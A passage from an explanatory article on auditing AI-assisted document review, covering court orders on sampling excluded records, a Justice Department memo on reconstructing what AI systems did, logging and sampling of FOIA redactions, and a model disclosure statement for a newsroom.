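Even a perfect elusion figure for aiR would cover only the documents that reached it. Keyword searches had already removed others, and Beeler declined to stop LinkedIn from running those searches first. Two of the 19 employees whose files were in question had 800 gigabytes between them, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the searches were too narrow. She gave the two sides 21 days to discuss better searches. The plaintiffs most needed a blind audit of everything LinkedIn had excluded, by keyword or by model.

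It is easiest to ask for a sample of the excluded documents at the start of a case, before either side knows whom the results will embarrass. The parties can use the first order on document searches to set the size of the sample, who will label it and what they will disclose. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) advises companies to keep measuring elusion, precision and recall, even though opponents can't demand the figures on speculation alone. Peck, a former judge, issued the first decision approving technology-assisted review in 2012.

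Other courts have ordered more disclosure. In *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), the lawsuit over the canceled humanities grants, the plaintiffs sought documents the government had withheld as privileged and more information about how it had searched. In February the court granted one motion in full and another in part.

### Reconstructing what a model did

In a memo on December 3, 2026, Blanche, by then the attorney general, told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular kind of log. It concerns companies, not the department's own document reviews, but Phang is asking the department for much the same kind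 of account.

One of the memo's sample questions is whether independent staff could reconstruct what an AI agent did. The triage team can test this in an afternoon by giving the log and 20 excluded records to a colleague from outside the project. The colleague then tries to explain how each record was excluded, without talking to anyone on the team. If the colleague can't explain five of them, the log is missing something.

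The memo also tells prosecutors to examine whether a company acted reasonably in choosing zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store what a customer sends or receives. Newsrooms have good reason to want this when they handle leaked files, and they can still keep a full log by saving the instructions and answers on their own computers.

The government also plans to expand its own use of AI on public records. Dent (2026), in *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*, reported in September that the plan covers FOIA requests and could lead agencies to withhold more. The worry is reasonable because victims can complain when a model fails to black out their names. Some did after the January release, and the department took down several thousand documents and media files that might have identified victims. But requesters can't see what is missing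 when a model blacks out too much, so an agency that adjusts its system in response to complaints may end up redacting more and more.

A useful log would record the legal ground for each redaction, whether a model or a person proposed it, and who approved it. Someone with access to the originals could then check a random sample. If 20 of 400 sampled redactions were unjustified, the agency could estimate that about 5% of all its redactions were, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. It would need a separate sample of the text it left visible to find names the model had missed. If a model also decides which records answer a request, the agency should audit the records it set aside, because the requester sees no redaction to challenge.

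### What to publish and what to show an inspector

A full log can do harm by revealing what a redaction was meant to hide. The file name might be "interview with" followed by a victim's name, or the reason given might be "medical record of a 15-year-old in Palm Beach". Even counts can identify someone if a category contains only one record.

Publishing a hash of each leaked file is risky because anyone who already has a file can compute its hash and look for it in the log. An employer could then work out which documents a source had copied, and if each employee's copy differed slightly, the match could identify the source. A newsroom can instead add a long random password to the entire log and publish a single hash of the result. This reveals nothing about the individual files, but if the newsroom later shows an inspector the log and password, the inspector can confirm that nobody has changed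 the log since publishing the hash.

Publishing the instruction can also help people evade it. If an auditor announces that it flags contracts whose price rises by more than 25%, some contractors will limit their increases to 24%. This matters for reviews that an agency repeats every year, like tax audits. The agency can show such cutoffs only to an inspector and publish how many problems its random audits found among the excluded cases. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a one-time release of old records, because people can't go back and change those records to evade the instruction.

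Publishing totals and letting a trusted person inspect the details works in most cases. Phang asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert who oversees compliance with a court's orders. The department's inspector general also began an audit of the release in April. Either could draw 1,500 of the roughly 2.5 million unpublished pages at random and read them privately, without anyone having to publish a victim's file. If none of those pages should have been public, the inspector could be 95% confident that the department had wrongly excluded no more than about 5,000 pages. If 150 should have been public, the problem would clearly be large.

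### A short disclosure

"We used AI with human oversight" is a common kind of disclosure, but it doesn't tell readers what nobody read. The team could publish something like this:

> We collected 1,000,000 records from the agency's March release. Of these, 25,000 had no readable text, and a filter removed 15,000 as copies. A language model [name and version] read the remaining 960,000, flagged 20,000 and rejected 940,000. Four reporters read the flagged records. We asked the model to flag records showing money, goods or services going to public officials or people connected with them. The full instruction appears below. We revised it twice and ran each version on every readable record. A colleague who did not work on the search read 1,500 randomly chosen excluded records mixed with flagged ones, without seeing the model's answers. Three of the excluded records were relevant. We estimate that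 we found 84% of the relevant records, and we are 95% confident that we found at least 66%. This was our only audit of the final version. The model missed six of ten handwritten test records, so we may have missed many payments recorded by hand. We have kept a log of every exclusion, and [name], who has no stake in our findings, has inspected it. Readers who know of a record we missed can write to [address].

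The recall estimate in the third paragraph depends on careful readers having confirmed which flagged records are relevant. If nobody has done this check, the team should give a wider range or leave out the recall figure.

An agency should add the number of records it withheld on each legal ground and explain how to appeal. An auditor should add the target it set before the test and who paid for the work. A newsroom working with leaked files may have to leave out the size of the collection and the name of its source, but it can still report what share of the records people read and the audit's results.

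The log also makes corrections easier to handle. If a reader sends in an invoice that the team missed, the team can look it up and learn whether the agency never released it, the filter removed it or the model rejected it. If the model rejected the invoice because it named no official, the team should reopen every record rejected for that reason before correcting the story.
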